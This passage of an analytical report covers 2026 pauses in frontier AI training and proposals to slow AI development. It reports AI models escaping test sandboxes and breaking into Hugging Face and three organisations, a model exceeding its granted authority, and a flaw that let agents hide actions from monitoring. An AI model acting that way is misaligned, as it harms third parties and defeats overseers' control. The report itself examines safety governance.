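The first of these followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, some of the test tasks were deliberately impossible. The models found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them.

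OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company continued smaller training runs to test its new safeguards.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of the simulated environments in which its models practise tasks.

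OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped other training of its most capable models and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company saying training resumed on 1 October.

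These pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes after a crash more than a company giving up a lead on principle. OpenAI had strong selfish reasons for them. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or an attack on a hospital, and the company could not safely continue until it knew how its models had escaped. The pauses were also short, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout.

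The permanent changes are better evidence of restraint. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also decided to train its frontier models without internet access. Its agents now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. A rival that trains its agents on the live internet avoids that expense and may get a model better at using real websites.

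Outsiders have only partly checked these improvements. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It gave up a new product while Anthropic was releasing new ones. This is a stronger example of restraint than the training pauses, because the company acted on its own tests before customers had the model. However, the model did not reliably stay within the authority it had been given, and many businesses would not want an agent that does things they have not approved, so OpenAI also had a commercial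 reason to withhold it.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic's last pause is the best candidate for restraint under competition. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry has to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous period safely.

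Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including senior people who had led the development of its models. If these reassignments last, they may set Anthropic back more than the delay, because engineers who build security systems are not making the next model more capable.

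Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Anthropic was also under heavy criticism, which gave it a reason other than competition to appear careful. More than 100 people had protested outside its San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading.

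TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more sceptical. It points out that nobody else can verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic will know when training really begins. The company can also decide for itself when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though some of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares that day.

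The same article contains good evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors on 26 October, before selling them any shares, that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a disclosure like this can lead to lawsuits, and the admission could only have made the shares less attractive to investors who wanted the fastest company.

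Anthropic could withstand the delay. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei said this would make up for part of the lost time.

The six-week delay slows Anthropic relative to its rivals more than it slows the technology. It is about half of a three-month lead, but it offsets only a small part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

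Anthropic may have given up more time earlier in the year. According to TechTrenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If so, one of the delays that set Anthropic back most came during the same months that it dropped its promise to pause. A company may still choose to pause without having promised to, but others can't plan on it.

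### Attempts to slow down together

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. TechTrenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The following month, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". These employees could pressure their companies but had no authority to make commitments for them.

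Amodei used almost the same phrase to title an essay he published on 12 September. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access similar to an employee's, and that industry and democratic governments jointly manage the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

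This was a limited example of one company's promise leading to another's. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They could solve much of the verification problem, because they might notice a training run hidden from outsiders. But neither company had promised to train more slowly, so the evaluators had no agreed pace to check.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei. On 15 September he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The unilateral restraint he was defending requires no agreement, but it gives a company no assurance that its rivals will wait too.

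In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that, apart from the evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The training delay suggests his conclusion was slightly too strong, but a company with that plan will find a long pause much harder to accept than a six-week one.

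On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord included Meta, which had rejected a joint slowdown two weeks earlier but could sign because the accord did not require one. An auditor might verify that a company follows its own procedures, but the signatories did not agree on a danger level at which all of them would stop, or on what would happen to one that broke its word. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, so the companies had little reason to expect him to punish anyone for going too fast.

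Amodei returned to the subject in his November essay, proposing that federal law require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. After training a significantly stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

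A waiting period is easier to check than a general promise to be careful. It starts when a company finishes training a model, and an evaluator with access to the company's systems could see whether researchers used the model before the period ended. A law could also add the penalties that a voluntary promise lacks, such as fines or a ban on release. Regulators would still need to define "significantly stronger", and companies would have an incentive to describe each new model as a minor improvement.

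Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own, less than a quarter as long as the shortest period Amodei proposed for the law. The company exempts research on safety, security and alignment, and decides for itself which projects qualify. A method that makes models follow instructions better could count as alignment work and also make them more useful for building their successors.

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may become. Such a ceiling would limit how far development goes, but companies could still race each other to reach it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. As of early December, the speed limit was still a proposal. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises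 a fuller policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The dialogue with China

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In late September, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in the United States, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

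The talks were making slow progress by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange ideas on how to test advanced models before release, but did not mention any limit on development.

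Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the warning channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested starting with cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already done this at Hugging Face, so the rule would cover at least one real incident.

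The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But neither government would learn from the channel whether the other's developers were training a stronger model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes a promise to slow down particularly hard to get from either side.
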